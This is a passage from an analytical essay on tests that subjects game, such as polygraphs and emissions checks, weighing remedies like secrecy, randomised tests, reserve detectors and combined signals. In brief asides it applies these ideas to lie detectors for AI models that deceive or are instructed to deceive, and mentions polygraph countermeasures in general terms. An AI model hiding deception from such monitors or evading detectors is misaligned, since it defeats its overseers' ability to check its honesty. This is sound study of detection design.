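The result assumes that the decision rule is linear, that the decision-maker cares only about the natural action, and that people differ in gaming ability. If everyone could game the score equally well, all scores would rise by the same amount and the decision-maker could subtract the increase.

The table also assumes that gaming ability is unrelated to the natural action. This is doubtful for spies, because those with the most to hide may also have had the most training. In their 2020 slides on the model, Frankel and Kartik note that a higher score can indicate a lower natural action when gaming ability and the natural action are negatively related and the weight is large. This is their model's counterpart to the case where s′ is below f.

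Evidence from school exams supports the opposite conclusion. *Stakes and Signals* compares similar Brazilian students who took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes school assessment or as an entrance exam for leading universities. The gap between richer and poorer students was wider on the high-stakes exam, which suggests that richer students had prepared for it. Yet the high-stakes scores better predicted how students did at university.

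Frankel and Kartik's model allows for this, because their advice can reverse when the decision-maker also values the ability to prepare. The Brazilian result probably doesn't carry over to polygraphs, because studying for an exam may well teach something useful at university, whereas learning to beat a polygraph doesn't help an agency that wants honest staff. It still shows that higher stakes don't always make a measure worse.

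### Designing a test that expects falsification

*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) considers a test designer who knows that subjects will try to cheat. One example is emissions testing, where carmakers have used devices that make a car run cleaner during the test. The regulator wants to approve only cars that meet the standard, but every carmaker wants approval. A carmaker can secretly falsify a car's result, but this costs more the further the result is from the truth.

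Suppose approval is worth 1 to a car's manufacturer, falsifying a result costs 0.5 per point, and the true standard is a score of 0. If the regulator approves every car that scores at least 0, the manufacturer of a car whose true score is −1 gains by cheating, because the one point it needs costs only 0.5. If the regulator instead requires a score of 2, that manufacturer would need three points at a cost of 1.5, which is more than approval is worth. The manufacturer of a car that truly scores 1 will still cheat, because it can reach 2 at a cost of 0.5. The regulator therefore approves exactly the cars that meet the true standard, but those with true scores below 2 pass only because their manufacturers cheat.

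This perfect outcome is possible only when falsification is expensive. When it is cheaper, the best test sets the highest possible standard and approves some bad cars at random, just often enough to discourage their makers from cheating. When it is cheaper still, the test must also reject some good cars. When it is free, no test of this kind provides any information.

A trained person can press their toes to the floor or count backwards during a polygraph test with very little effort, which puts the polygraph near the bad end of this scale. A stricter threshold would also require innocent people to use countermeasures successfully, but the available evidence suggests that their attempts may backfire. Even where the design works, it burdens honest subjects. In an earlier version of the paper, Skreta and Perez warned that the burden of falsification on the person tested could be large.

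Perez-Richet and Skreta find that detecting falsification is most valuable when falsifying is easy, which is a good argument for research on recognising countermeasures. But they assume that the decision-maker can see exactly how a subject falsifies, whereas polygraph examiners have mostly done little better than guessing when they try to spot countermeasures.

### Which remedies are worth their cost?

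Keeping a test's workings secret should lower c, but mainly among people who would otherwise have read about the test and improvised countermeasures. A foreign intelligence service is more likely to learn how the test works anyway, and the National Research Council noted in 2003 that advice on beating the polygraph was already easy to find. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. The council expected classified research on countermeasures to be less reliable because outsiders can't check it. When it asked Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory how its polygraph scoring software worked, the laboratory didn't provide enough detail for anyone to verify its claims. An innocent employee who fails a secret test has no way to show what went wrong.

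Choosing the test at random makes preparation less useful. If a guilty suspect can prepare for only one of two tests, and preparation lowers detection from 0.8 to 0.5, the average detection rate is 0.65. A suspect who passes then has a 29 per cent chance of being guilty, instead of 37 per cent. Frankel and Kartik cite work by Braverman and Garg, who argue that random decisions can make classification more accurate and reduce the burden of manipulation. The benefit disappears if one countermeasure beats both tests. Random choice could also give two honest people different verdicts for the same answers, and one of the tests may have a higher false positive rate.

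Cundy and Gleave recommend holding a second detector in reserve for AI models, but this is harder with people. A person who fails a test that nobody has mentioned will want to know why, and any explanation reveals something about the test. The main harm to honest subjects is a second chance of a false alarm. If the false alarms on two tests are independent and a failure on either counts, the false positive rate rises from 16 to 29 per cent. A false alarm may force a developer to repeat a model's training run, but it can end a person's career. The National Research Council quotes a commission on FBI security as saying that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left officers effectively suspended, sometimes for years.

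Combining independent signals has the strongest case, because it can raise detection without raising false alarms. Suppose two tests like the one above err independently, and the agency raises each threshold so that together they still flag 16 per cent of innocent people. If scores follow bell curves, the pair catches about 89 per cent of untrained liars, compared with 80 per cent for one test. The gain should be larger against liars who can beat only one of the tests. For AI models, Kumar suggests that probes may help detect that a model is operating under instructions to deceive, but that checking whether its answer is false requires another method. For people, the best independent evidence often comes from investigating facts such as their finances and contacts, which intrudes on the private lives of many who have done nothing wrong. As of 2003, the National Research Council had found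 no serious studies of how well the polygraph works when combined with other screening methods.

None of these remedies shows how well a test works against a subject who understands it. To measure that, researchers have to recruit opponents, explain the test to them, let them practise and reward them for passing. They should also include honest people with the same information, since awareness may change f as well as k. The council recommended research on which countermeasures work, why they work, how easily people learn them and whether examiners can detect them.

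Such trials need to be fairly large. If 20 trained opponents all fail to beat a test, the true pass rate could be as high as about 14 per cent (the upper limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval). They also have to be repeated as countermeasures improve, and publishing the details could help people who want to cheat. But the honest participants are volunteers whose jobs don't depend on the result, so this remedy burdens honest people less than any of the others. It is also the only one that measures k directly, and without an estimate of k an agency can't tell whether the other remedies are working.
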